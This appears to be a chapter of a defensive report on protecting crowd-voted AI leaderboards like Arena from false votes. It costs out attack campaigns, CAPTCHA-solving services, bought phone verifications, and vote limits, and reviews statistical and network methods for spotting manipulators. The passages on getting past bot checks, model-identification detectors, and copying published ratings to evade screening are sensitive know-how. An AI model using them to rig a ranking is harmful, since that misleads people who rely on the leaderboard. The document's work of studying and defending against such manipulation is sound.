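A site can deter false votes by making them cost more than the attacker gains from them. Attackers pay for accounts, each action they take on the site, and a way to recognise the target model's answers. Every defence below raises at least one of these costs, and most also drive away some honest voters.

### The cost of a campaign

Yangsibo Huang and co-authors combined the costs in one formula:

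cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + cost of identifying models.

N is the number of actions, m is the most actions the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. An action is a battle or a vote, whichever the site limits or checks.

The team estimated that identifying models would cost at most $440. Its detectors used 200 prompts, and collecting sample answers from ten proprietary and 20 open models cost at most $2.20 per prompt.

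The simulated campaign that lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first used 696 false votes in 45,000 battles. On a site with no defences, the campaign costs $440, because one account is enough and battles are free. If each account needs a verified phone number, which costs $0.26, and is limited to 50 battles, the attacker needs 900 accounts. These cost $234, which brings the total to $674.

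If the limit is 50 battles a day, an attacker who spreads the campaign over 30 days gets 1,500 battles from each account. Thirty accounts are then enough, and they cost $7.80. An operator should therefore calculate m for a whole campaign.

The formula leaves out the attacker's own time, software and network addresses, so real campaigns cost somewhat more.

### Bot checks

Bot checks usually come first because they work without accounts. The most familiar kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A check before each battle or vote adds work to each action an attacker takes. According to Huang, by January 2025 Arena was using Cloudflare's bot protection and adding Google's reCAPTCHA and a login.

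Commercial services sell solutions to CAPTCHAs. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on web pages built for the purpose. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. All seven passed the puzzle-based reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that handled Cloudflare's Turnstile always passed that too. Against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores each visit without showing a puzzle, success rates ranged from zero to 63% and averaged 23%.

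At the highest price for solving CAPTCHAs, requiring one before each of the 45,000 battles adds $225 to the cost of the campaign. Requiring one only before each vote adds just $3.48, because an attacker who votes only when the target model appears skips most battles. Even reCAPTCHA v3 adds little. The most successful solving service charged at most $3.00 per 1,000 attempts, so 1,000 passes cost about $4.80 if the attacker also pays for failures.

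AI agents that operate a web browser can now solve many CAPTCHAs without such a service. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the plain versions. When the test also checked whether the clicks and drags were a plausible way to reach the answer, Claude's success rate on eight of those kinds fell from 88% to 24%. The best model reached 45% under this check.

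Puzzles designed to defeat agents did better in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), but that advantage may not last. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 20 kinds of puzzle and raised its success rate from 11.4% to 71.7%, higher than any of the three commercial models they tested achieved. They released the model and the training data.

| Study | Date | Test | People | Best AI result |
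|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | February 2026 | Puzzles designed to defeat agents | 98.8% | 5.9% |
| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | Ten plain kinds | not shown | 90% |
| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | Harder versions of five kinds | not shown | 62% |
| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | Eight kinds, with clicks and drags checked | not shown | 45% |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 20 kinds | 94.1% | 71.7% |

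The February and June tests used older models than those now leading Arena's table, so current agents probably do better. A CAPTCHA still stops simple scripts, but passing one no longer shows that a person is present.

Honest visitors lose time to these checks and sometimes fail them. The people in Zhang's test failed about one puzzle in 17. In a case cited in a United Nations University article, a sign-up form's completion rate rose from 48% to 64% after invisible checks replaced its CAPTCHA. By those figures, the CAPTCHA had turned away a quarter of the people who would otherwise have signed up. Visual puzzles exclude people with poor eyesight in particular, and scored checks tend to count against people who block tracking.

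### Login and phone verification

A login requirement raises the price per account. It also lets the site count votes per account instead of per network address.

Most honest visitors already have an email or social media account, so logging in takes them little effort. But Huang and co-authors warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. If they stop asking about health or money, for example, the mix of prompts changes, and the ranking can change with it. Requiring a login through one company's accounts also excludes people who can't or won't have an account there.

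Phone verification sends a code by text message (SMS) to the number a new user gives. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards offer to receive these codes for other people. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

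| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | Cost of 900 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,437 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $2,916 |
| United States | $0.26 | $234 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $90 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $72 |

Sellers suspended sales of Russian phone numbers in September 2025 after Russia banned third-party account registration. Others remain cheap, and sellers keep millions of American and British verifications in stock. If a site accepts numbers from any country, an attacker can buy the cheapest ones.

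Prices also depend on the platform. A verification cost an average of $0.10 for X and $0.11 for LinkedIn, but $1.02 for WhatsApp. A ranking site that accepts logins from another platform therefore gets roughly the protection that platform's price provides.

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased codes, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms recognise and block. At a 21% success rate, a $0.26 verification costs $1.24 per working account. Blocking virtual numbers raises an attacker's costs, but it also shuts out honest people who use internet phone services.

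The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. A ranking site could also ask for identity documents, which should make accounts harder to buy in bulk. But it would have to protect those documents, and it would lose visitors who have none or don't want to share them. The remaining voters would probably be more committed to the site than its ordinary users.

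### Vote limits

A limit on votes or battles lowers m, so the attacker needs more accounts. Huang suggests basing the limit on honest users' activity, for example at the median. But a limit at the median would affect about half of honest users. In the data Huang used, people cast an average of only 3.5 votes each.

Even a strict limit is inexpensive to get around when accounts are cheap. If each account could join only ten battles in total, the campaign would need 4,500 accounts, which would cost $1,170 at the American price. A limit of three battles would raise the cost to $3,900.

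Limits also remove honest votes, although one person's tenth vote adds less information than the first. If the correlation between a person's votes is 0.05, as in the first section's example, 100 votes from one person are worth about 17 independent votes, and ten are worth about seven. Cutting a heavy voter from 100 votes to ten loses about 60% of the information rather than 90%. It also reduces the influence of enthusiasts, which may make the ranking more representative or may remove people with specialist questions.

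Arena could go on letting visitors vote as often as they like and still limit how many of each person's votes count.

### New prompts and skipped battles

An attacker who has prepared detectors for 200 prompts can keep reusing those prompts. Huang therefore proposes rejecting repeated prompts or giving them less weight. The attacker would then have to prepare a new prompt for each action, which costs about $2.20.

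The cost of an attack depends on when the site treats a prompt as used. If it does so only after a vote, the attacker can resend the prompt until the target model appears, and the campaign needs 696 prompts and costs $1,531. If it does so as soon as the prompt is sent, the campaign needs 45,000 prompts and costs $99,000. Of the defences in the formula, this second rule raises the attacker's cost by far the most.

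The cost stays high only if each prompt needs its own detector. Fleisig and colleagues' tests on real Arena answers suggest that software can recognise some models without a prepared prompt, which would bring the cost per prompt close to zero. A developer can also recognise its own model's answers to any prompt if the model has a hidden watermark.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from every prompt on earlier days. A strict rule against repeated prompts would therefore affect about a quarter of prompts, mostly greetings and other common openings. Losing votes on "hello" does little harm, but the rule would also penalise people who ask many models the same question.

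Because target-only attackers skip most battles, a site can also lower m for battles by limiting how many an account may view without voting. If an account had to vote in at least one battle in six, the 45,000-battle campaign would need 7,500 votes instead of 696. The extra votes would give the site more evidence of false voting, but the attacker could use them for any-pair voting.

Many honest visitors want free answers and have no interest in voting. If they had to vote to continue, they might leave or click at random, so a site should let them keep chatting without entering more battles.

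The next table compares the cost of each measure for the Gemini campaign with its cost for a new model. It uses the fourth section's estimate that a five-point gain takes 43 false votes in 2,800 battles.

| Measure | Gemini 1.5 Pro | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No defences, prompts reused | $440 | $440 |
| CAPTCHA before each battle, at $5 per 1,000 | $225 | $14 |
| Phone verification, 50 battles a day for 30 days | $8 | $0.52 |
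| Phone verification, ten battles per account in total | $1,170 | $73 |
| New prompt for each vote, replacing the $440 | $1,531 | $95 |
| New prompt for each battle, replacing the $440 | $99,000 | $6,160 |

A site that combined the CAPTCHA, the ten-battle limit and a new prompt for each vote would raise the cost of the Gemini campaign to about $2,900, still less than the $12,500 that the bettor in the second section could spend before losing money. For the new model, the same defences would lower the attacker's cost from $440 to about $180, because 43 new prompts cost less than preparing 200 reusable ones. These defences add a cost for each battle or vote, so they give the least protection when a model has few votes.

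An attacker can also hire people, who pass every check because they have their own phones, documents and browsers. At one minute per battle, 45,000 battles take 750 hours, which costs $3,750 at $5 an hour. Huang therefore considers it almost impossible to stop an attacker who can afford to hire many voters.

### Why a site cannot rule out sybil accounts

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur explained that if a system knows its participants only through their messages, it can distinguish two people from one person with two accounts only by setting a task that one person cannot do twice at once. Even then, someone with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. The site can't make the task much harder, because the weakest honest participant must still be able to complete it.

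Every participant must also complete the task at the same time. Otherwise one person can create any number of accounts by reusing the same resources to complete the task for each one. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not solve this, because enough false accounts, once admitted, can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, excluding false accounts requires a central authority that certifies identities.

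A CAPTCHA requires human attention, which is scarce, but visitors solve it at different times, so one person can open many accounts. Phone verification relies on telephone companies to vouch for users, so a false identity costs as much as a phone number. Identity document checks rely on governments to do the same. Each method limits sybil accounts (multiple accounts controlled by one person) only as far as its resource is scarce or its authority is careful.

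*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Nguyen Tran and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system that limits votes rather than accounts. SumUp uses a network of trust links, such as friendships on a social site. It counts a vote only if a path of links with room for that vote connects a trusted starting point to the voter. Most links can carry one vote, but links near the starting point can carry more.

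An attacker may create 1,000 accounts and link them all to one another. But if only five honest people have linked to any of them, all the false votes must pass through those five links, so only about five count. Creating more accounts doesn't raise this limit, which depends on how many honest people the attacker has deceived.

SumUp relies on people linking only to others they trust and on honest voters being well connected. Most visitors to a model ranking arrive without such links, so the site would have to build a trust network or use an existing one. Newcomers with few links would lose votes, while a group of real fans with real friends in the network would keep theirs. SumUp is also designed for single votes on items such as news stories, so a ranking site would have to decide how to limit repeated votes on many pairs of models.

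### Recruited and verified panels

A site can choose its voters instead of letting anyone register. Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, runs a ranking called HUMAINE with people from set demographic groups in the United States and Britain. Scale AI, which sells training data, bases its SEAL Showdown ranking on votes from its own network of contributors.

To influence a panel, an attacker must get accounts accepted by the recruiter or bribe existing members. The panel's operator knows how many people voted and can decide how often each person votes. The operator can also correct for over- or underrepresented groups, whereas the operator of an open site may not know who its visitors are.

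Recruiting voters introduces its own biases. Huang cites earlier research in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated generated text very differently from how schoolteachers did. People paid to do set tasks may also ask different questions from people who need help with their work. A recruited panel gives an operator more control over who votes, but its results may apply less well to ordinary use.

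Large panels are expensive to maintain. If a battle takes two minutes and participants earn $12 an hour, each vote costs $0.40. Since every battle includes two models, giving 30 models 3,000 battles each takes 45,000 battles and costs $18,000 before fees. If the operator buys fewer votes, one bribed participant has more influence on the rankings.

A panel also requires readers to trust the company that runs it, because verifying voters doesn't protect a ranking from its operator. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

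### Paying anyone who votes

Yupp had open registration and paid users for feedback. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users spent credits to use AI models and earned credits by giving feedback, with better feedback earning more. They could exchange the credits for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. Yupp used the feedback for a public ranking and launched a test version of it in June 2025.

The company had shut down by April 2026, according to Nico's newsletter article *Paid to use AI*, which describes it as a failed feedback marketplace. Shortly before it closed, users could compare more than 800 models. The closure alone is not evidence that false votes had distorted the ranking.

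Paying voters lowers an attacker's cost per action and can make it negative. If a site paid one cent for each battle, the attacker would earn $450 from the 45,000-battle campaign, slightly more than the $440 needed to identify the models. Payment also attracts people who only want the money and have a reason to vote quickly, whether or not they have read the answers.

Paying more for better feedback discourages random clicking only if the site can recognise a good vote, which is hard when honest people disagree. If the site rewards agreement with other voters, people earn the most by voting for the answer they expect the majority to choose, even when they prefer the other one.

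## Screening single voters for abnormal votes

Some false votes will get past any bot check or vote limit, so a site also has to look for them among the votes it has accepted. The simplest approach is to check each account individually to see whether it votes like everyone else.

### Testing one account

Yangsibo Huang and co-authors propose a test that needs only past votes. It calculates how surprising an account's votes would be if the account were honest. Unlike theirs, the version below also factors in each model's opponent.

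1. Use other people's votes to estimate the chance of each verdict in every battle the account voted on. The ratings can supply these chances through the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Multiply the chances of the verdicts the account gave. For n votes, the likelihood is L = P(x1) × P(x2) × … × P(xn).
3. Calculate T = −2 ln L, which grows as the votes become more surprising.
4. Simulate many honest accounts that see the same battles and vote with the estimated chances, and calculate T for each.
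5. Find the p-value, the share of simulated accounts whose T is at least as large as the real account's. If it is below a chosen level α, flag the account. Huang uses α = 0.01.

Suppose an account votes in ten battles, and in each one 80% of honest voters would prefer the stronger model. T is then 4.5 plus 2.8 for each vote for the weaker model. An honest account has a 3.3% chance of casting five or more such votes and a 0.6% chance of casting six or more, so the test flags an account at six.

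The test fails when the models are evenly matched. Each verdict then has a 50% chance, so every possible set of ten votes has the same T and the p-value is always 1. An account could vote for the same model ten times without looking unusual.

To cover this case, Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for accounts whose votes always improve one model's position. If honest votes help a model half the time, an honest voter has a 0.8% chance of casting seven helpful votes in a row. An operator who doesn't know which of 129 models an account might favour has to test all of them, and needs 14 helpful votes in a row for the same confidence. An account that manipulates only some of its votes can still escape detection.

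### The first Chatbot Arena test

The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair. It codes a verdict as 0 if the first-listed model wins and 1 if the second does, and gives each vote its own p-value:

p = (1 + number of past verdicts at least as high) / (1 + number of past verdicts).

After j votes, it combines them by a method from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

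M = −2 × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pj).

The test checks M at five randomly chosen points within an account's first 100 votes, so nobody can plan around them. It flags the account if M exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. Because five checks give five chances of a false alarm, each uses a significance level of α/5.

This threshold suits p-values that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but a vote has only a few possible outcomes, so the test misses some very unlikely behaviour. For example, ten votes in a row for models that only 20% of earlier voters chose have a chance of about one in ten million, but they give M = 32.2, which is below the threshold of 35.0 at α = 0.1. The simulated p-value described above would flag the account. The published formula also cannot detect unusual votes for the first-listed model, because it gives every such vote p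 = 1.

The researchers tried the test on 25 abnormal users, whom they had picked by hand for repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. They compared them with 25 normal users who had each cast at least 50 votes. *Chatbot Arena* gives these results:

| α | Abnormal users flagged | Normal users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| 0.3 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

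The paper describes this as a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure fits the share of flags that were correct at α = 0.1 (13 of 14). The detection rate was 52%. With so few normal users, the real false-alarm rate at that level could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The abnormal users were spammers, so the trial is weak evidence of whether the test would catch people who try to look normal. The researchers also found that the test missed users who behaved oddly only some of the time.

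*SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models on questions about scientific literature, adopted the same test with the same formulas.

### Attackers who copy the public ranking

Huang and co-authors tested two kinds of attacker, both of which always favour the target model. One votes at random when the target is absent, and the likelihood test catches it because it disagrees with honest voters too often. The other follows the published ratings in those battles, so it votes much as an honest person would and easily avoids detection.

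The proposed remedy is to publish slightly wrong ratings. The site keeps the true ratings private and adds random noise to the ones it shows. An attacker who copies the altered table then makes slightly different choices from honest voters. Since the site knows both sets of ratings, it can compare the two explanations directly:

likelihood ratio = P(votes | copies the altered table) / P(votes | honest).

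A high ratio points to an attacker. In Huang's simulations, more noise improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks.

A rough calculation suggests that the noise would have to be large. Suppose two models are level, but the altered table puts one 20 points ahead, so the attacker chooses that model 53% of the time rather than 50%. Reaching a ratio of 100 to 1 would then take about 2,800 such votes on average. If the table is wrong by 100 points, it would take about 120, which is still more than most accounts cast.

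Arena could hardly publish scores with errors that large, because only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in its text table in November 2026. Prediction markets also settle bets on the published table, where the leader may be only a few points ahead, so the noise could change which bets pay out.

### Three defences against target-only and any-pair voting

Min and colleagues tested a rule against repeated choices, the likelihood test and a filter for unlikely votes.

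Their rule against repetition suspends an account that makes the same choice in a long run of battles, and discards its next 200 votes. Skipping a vote counts as a choice, so the rule catches attackers who vote only when their target model appears and skip nearly every other battle. Even when the rule allowed runs of up to 100, it removed 80% of the attacker's gain in rank. If 129 models are drawn with equal probability, the target is absent from 100 battles in a row about 21% of the time, so such an attacker soon triggers the rule. The rule does little harm to honest voting, since a visitor who skips 100 battles in a row contributes few votes. But an attacker can evade it by casting random votes instead of skipping.

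The likelihood test caught those random votes. It also caught any-pair voting by an attacker who used the full vote log, but when that attacker made about 20% of its votes normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of its gain in rank.

Any-pair voting based only on the published ratings was hard to detect from the start, probably because of how the attacker chooses votes. The attacker votes against whichever model is closer in rating to the target. The targets ranked around 92nd of 129, so in about half of all battles both models rank above the target, and the closer one is the weaker one. The attacker then votes for the stronger model, as most honest people would.

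The third defence ignores who cast a vote. It discards any vote for a model whose opponent had more than a set chance of winning. The table shows how many ranks the target gained under a loose and a strict limit:

| Voting method | Discard upsets above 90% | Discard upsets above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 5 | 3 |
| Any-pair, with the vote log | 10 | 6 |
| Any-pair, with published ratings only | 9 | 7 |

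Even the strict filter leaves more than half of each gain, and it harms honest voting. Once a model leads by more than 147 points, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, the filter deletes every win by the weaker model, although honest voters would give it up to 30% of the battles. The fitted ratings would then exaggerate the gap, and an underrated new model would lose the votes that could correct its rating. The filter also does nothing in a close race. A 34-point lead implies a 55% chance of winning, so no vote among the top fifteen text models would be unlikely enough to discard.

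### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate test flags many honest people if false voters are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 voters are false, and a test detects 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 80 false voters, but also 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a),

where f is the share of voters who are false, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. Applying the rates from the *Chatbot Arena* trial to the same 10,000 voters gives much worse results:

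| Test | False voters flagged | Honest voters flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, α = 0.1 | 52 | 396 | 12% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, α = 0.3 | 84 | 3,168 | 3% |

If a test detects 80% of false voters, its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09% for nine in ten flags to be correct. A site can reach that rate by choosing a much smaller α, but it will then miss more false voters.

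The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the site does next. Deleting the votes of 99 honest people picked at random from 9,900 loses 1% of the honest votes and barely widens the confidence intervals. The damage is greater if those people share a language or a taste. An operator can also respond to a flag by asking for stronger verification, inspecting the account, or giving the account's votes less weight (see "Choosing a counting rule that limits false votes").

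Arena's April 2026 policy does not describe how the site screens voters. Without knowing the threshold and the number of flagged accounts, outsiders cannot estimate how many honest voters the screening excludes.

### Accounts with one or two votes

The examples so far assume that every account has cast enough votes to judge. If honest voters would cast each of an account's n votes with chance q, the smallest p-value the account can reach is qⁿ. A single vote can therefore reach a p-value of 1% only if at most 1% of honest voters would have cast it, which requires a gap of about 800 rating points between the models. Two votes can reach 1% if each had a chance of 10% or less, which requires gaps of about 380 points. If the models are 100 points apart, it takes five votes in a row for the lower-rated model.

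Most accounts don't cast that many votes, since the average in Huang's data was only 3.5. In the public log that Chen and colleagues studied, the busiest 1% of voter codes cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models, so screening can cover a good part of the votes even though most voters cast too few to be judged.

An attacker with many accounts can cast too few votes from each one for it to be judged. The 43 false wins that raise a new model by five points could come from 43 accounts with one vote each. At $0.26 per American phone verification, these accounts cost about $11. Only comparing accounts with one another can reveal such a campaign, which the section "Finding groups of accounts that vote together" covers.

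### Honest voters who look abnormal

The likelihood test can also flag careless voters, because their votes resemble a random attacker's. In the earlier example, someone who votes at random has a 38% chance of being flagged after ten battles and a 75% chance after twenty. Removing these votes can improve a ranking based on few votes. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in Arena 55k with random ones, one model rose five places and another fell five. But a site that counts each careless voter it catches as a manipulator will overestimate how often people attack it.

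Individual careless votes are hard to tell from honest disagreement. Zhao's team asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means complete agreement, the students' ratings scored between −12 and 27. A filter that removes people for disagreeing would therefore remove careful voters too. Zhao's team suggests comparing each person's overall ranking of the models, on which people tend to agree more than on single answers. This takes many votes per person, so it can't help with occasional visitors. The researchers also suggest asking voters for written reasons.

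Experts can look abnormal because they notice errors that others miss. In the *Chatbot Arena* paper, graduate students checked the facts in a random sample of battles and agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other more often, and the paper attributes most of the difference to voters who overlooked mistakes. In these battles the experts preferred the stronger model more often than the crowd did, so a test that counts only votes for the lower-ranked model would not flag them. The same test could flag a specialist in a field where a lower-ranked model gives better answers.

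Speakers of rare languages face the same problem. Suppose a model loses 80% of its battles overall but wins 60% of its battles in one rare language. An honest speaker of that language who votes in ten such battles has a 63% chance of being flagged.

Comparing each vote with past votes in the same language would help, but there may be too few of them. LMArena's one-language table from December 2025 had 52,096 votes for 178 models, or about three votes for each possible pair. With three past votes on a pair, the *Chatbot Arena* formula cannot produce a p-value below 0.25, so no single vote can look very surprising. Calculating each vote's probability from the language's own ratings avoids this limit, though those ratings are also uncertain. In such a small pool, false votes may also make up much of the history that the test treats as normal. The operator should at least leave out the account's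 own votes when estimating which votes to expect.

### Changing standards among honest voters

A test also goes wrong if honest voting changes and the expected votes are not updated. Chen and colleagues followed 14 pairs of unchanged models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Suppose a site still expects a 15.5% share of such verdicts and flags any account with at least 15 of them in 50 votes. This limit would originally have flagged 0.7% of honest accounts, but it flags 17% once the real share reaches 23.3%. The change affects both newcomers and regular voters.

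The site can estimate expected votes from votes cast in the same month as those it is testing. It should do this separately for each language if it has enough votes, because the monthly rise ranged from 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points across the seven most common languages. Chen and colleagues also tested a correction that measures each month's change on other models' pairs and subtracts it. For the 18 models they examined, this cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Because the correction for each model leaves out that model's own battles, false votes in them cannot distort it.

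Another option is to test only the votes that pick a winner. The stronger model's share of these votes held steady in 2024, but it had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when the log contained few votes and few models. An operator of a new ranking should therefore expect even these preferences to shift at first and recalculate the expected votes often.

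## Finding groups of accounts that vote together

The 43 false wins that lift a new model by five points can come from 43 accounts that each look normal alone. But if honest voters would split evenly, the chance that 43 honest votes would all go the same way is one in 8.8 trillion. It is hard to know which 43 accounts, out of thousands, to examine together.

Finding groups of accounts that vote together matters most when there are few votes, because an attacker can then change a rank with a few dozen votes, without using any account twice. Sometimes there are too few votes for even group evidence to help, because one false vote can tie the top two models.

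Finance researchers have worked on a similar problem, wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to fake market activity, often through anonymous accounts.

### Digits and round numbers

*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined 448 million trades that 29 cryptocurrency exchanges reported between July and November 2019. The records did not show who made each trade, so the researchers looked for signs of fabrication in the amounts. They used three exchanges licensed by New York State as the standard for honest trading.

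One test used Benford's law, under which the first digit of an amount is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d). That gives 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Low digits are common because amounts tend to grow and shrink by percentages. An amount has to double for its first digit to go from 1 to 2, but has to grow by only 11% to get from 9 to 10. Another test checked for round amounts, which people, unlike trading software, prefer. The last test compared the frequency of very large trades with the pattern known from other markets.

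Unusual patterns appeared only on the unlicensed exchanges. The ten with the most web traffic failed more than 20% of the tests, and the other 16 failed more than 60%.

Cong and colleagues also used the preference for round amounts to estimate how much trading was fake. Suppose honest markets have three unrounded trades for every round one. If an exchange reports 100 round trades and 1,000 unrounded ones, the method expects only 300 unrounded trades and counts the other 700, or 64% of all the exchange's trades, as fake. They estimated that on average 77.5% of the volume on unlicensed exchanges was fake. The method assumes that honest customers everywhere like round amounts about as much as those of the three licensed exchanges do.

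A website ranked the exchanges by volume, which gave them a motive to fake it, similar to a model developer's motive to manipulate votes. An exchange that faked 70% of its volume rose by 46 places.

### Loops of trades

In *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, Victor and Weintraud (2021) could see which accounts were trading because the two exchanges they studied, IDEX and EtherDelta, recorded every trade on a public blockchain. They collected 8.9 million trades from 2017 to 2020 and drew each one as an arrow from seller to buyer. If A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A, the exchange reports a volume of 300 tokens although nobody's holdings have changed.

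The search for such loops had three steps:

1. For each token, find sets of accounts in which the arrows lead from every account to every other and back.
2. Keep the sets that recur at least 100 times.
3. Within an hour, a day or a week, look for a run of trades that leaves every account's holding unchanged, to within 1% of the average trade.

The search found wash trades worth $159 million, which made up 4% of all trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta. Most involved one account trading with itself or two accounts trading with each other. These figures are a minimum because the search used strict limits. Trade sizes on both exchanges looked natural, probably because wash trades were too small a share of the total to distort the overall pattern, so the tests of amounts would have missed them.

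Victor and Weintraud also considered limiting how often two accounts may trade with each other. They warned that this could block honest trades in a token with few traders, because those traders have few partners to choose from.

### Closed clusters on Polymarket

A loop of trades is easy to break, sometimes by accident. In November 2024, two Polymarket accounts passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until an apparently unrelated trader took one side of a trade. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and proposes a method that doesn't depend on finding a loop. It looks for accounts that repeatedly sell what they bought and trade mostly with other accounts that do the same.

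The method first gives each account a starting score, the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. It then repeatedly updates the score:

new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners),

where partners count in proportion to the volume traded with them. The scores settle at fixed values. Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other both keep a score of 1. A market maker, a trader who constantly offers to buy and sell, also closes positions all the time but deals with the public. If its customers all start at 0 and trade only with it, its score falls to 2/3 and theirs rise to 1/3.

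Finally, the method sets a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market and flags trades in which both accounts reach it. It chooses the threshold that best separates the flagged accounts from the rest. If the flagged accounts do more than 10% of their trading with outsiders at every threshold, the method flags nothing in that market.

Sirolly and colleagues applied this method to every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. It flagged 24% of all shares traded and 14% of the 1.26 million accounts. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. The flagged share was 45% in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Traders had an incentive to inflate their volume because they hoped Polymarket would reward active users with a new digital token. Polymarket also charged no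 fees and did not check identities.

Nobody knows which trades were fake, and the researchers stress that their figures are estimates (Fortune, 2025). With one fixed threshold for all markets, the flagged share is 18% at a threshold of 0.99 and 29% at 0.9. Money transfers between accounts give some independent support for the method. One network of 1,028 accounts got its money through a single account, and the method flagged 99.9% of the trading within that network. When the researchers ran Victor and Weintraud's loop search on the same data, it caught only 26.5% of the volume their own method flagged.

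The method also failed to flag some clear cases, including the trades of one account whose 1,811 partners were all created within 18 minutes of one another. It can also raise false alarms, especially in thin markets, where two strangers may happen to open and close positions against each other. The researchers reduce this risk by scoring accounts on their activity in all markets together.

### Groups that approve the same things

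Fake approval on social sites resembles voting more than trading does, because each account endorses something. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that Facebook used against false "likes" for the pages of businesses and other organisations. The method uses only who liked which page and when.

The method looks for lockstep behaviour, in which at least n accounts like the same m pages, each page within a set period. The period can fall at a different time for each page, and an account may miss a few of the pages. Checking every combination would take too long, so the search starts from a random like:

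1. Find the accounts that liked the same page at about the same time.
2. Add other pages that many of those accounts also liked close together in time.
3. Drop accounts that match too few of the pages, add others that fit, and adjust the time period for each page.
4. Repeat, and report the group if it reaches the minimum size.

Facebook keeps its settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example in which a group is suspicious if at least 20 accounts like the same five pages, with the likes on each page falling within one week. Someone with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four pages without forming a suspicious group. On any further page, no more than 19 of those accounts could like it in any week. Waiting between pages would not help, because the method compares timing separately for each page.

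*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) used the same algorithm on GitHub, where programmers share software projects and mark the ones they like with a star. It looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which at least 25 of the accounts starred each project within 30 days. It also looked for throwaway accounts, which had starred one project and done almost nothing else.

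Among 326 million stars given from July 2019 to December 2024, they found six million suspected fakes, 4.93 million of them from lockstep groups. They then kept only projects with a burst, meaning a month in which more than 50 stars were suspected and these made up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to exceed 10% of the project's total. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

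To check the results, the researchers counted how many of the suspected projects and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub:

| Sample | Projects deleted | Accounts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparison | 5% | 4% |
| Throwaway accounts, before the burst filter | 14% | 19% |
| Throwaway accounts, after the burst filter | 79% | 72% |
| Lockstep groups, before the burst filter | 82% | 23% |
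| Lockstep groups, after the burst filter | 91% | 49% |

Deletion is only indirect evidence of fake stars, since GitHub may have removed many of the projects for spreading malware. In a separate check against a known malware campaign, the method found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. The table also suggests that a burst of single-use accounts on one project is much stronger evidence of fake stars than one such account, which is weak evidence by itself.

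He and colleagues caution that their evidence alone does not justify punishing anyone, and that doing so would usually require private data such as network addresses. Even if 99% of the flagged projects had bought stars, about 180 would be innocent.

Attackers can also disguise their accounts with ordinary activity. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues) describes a method designed to withstand this. In a Twitter network of 1.47 billion follower links, the method found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

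### From trades and likes to votes

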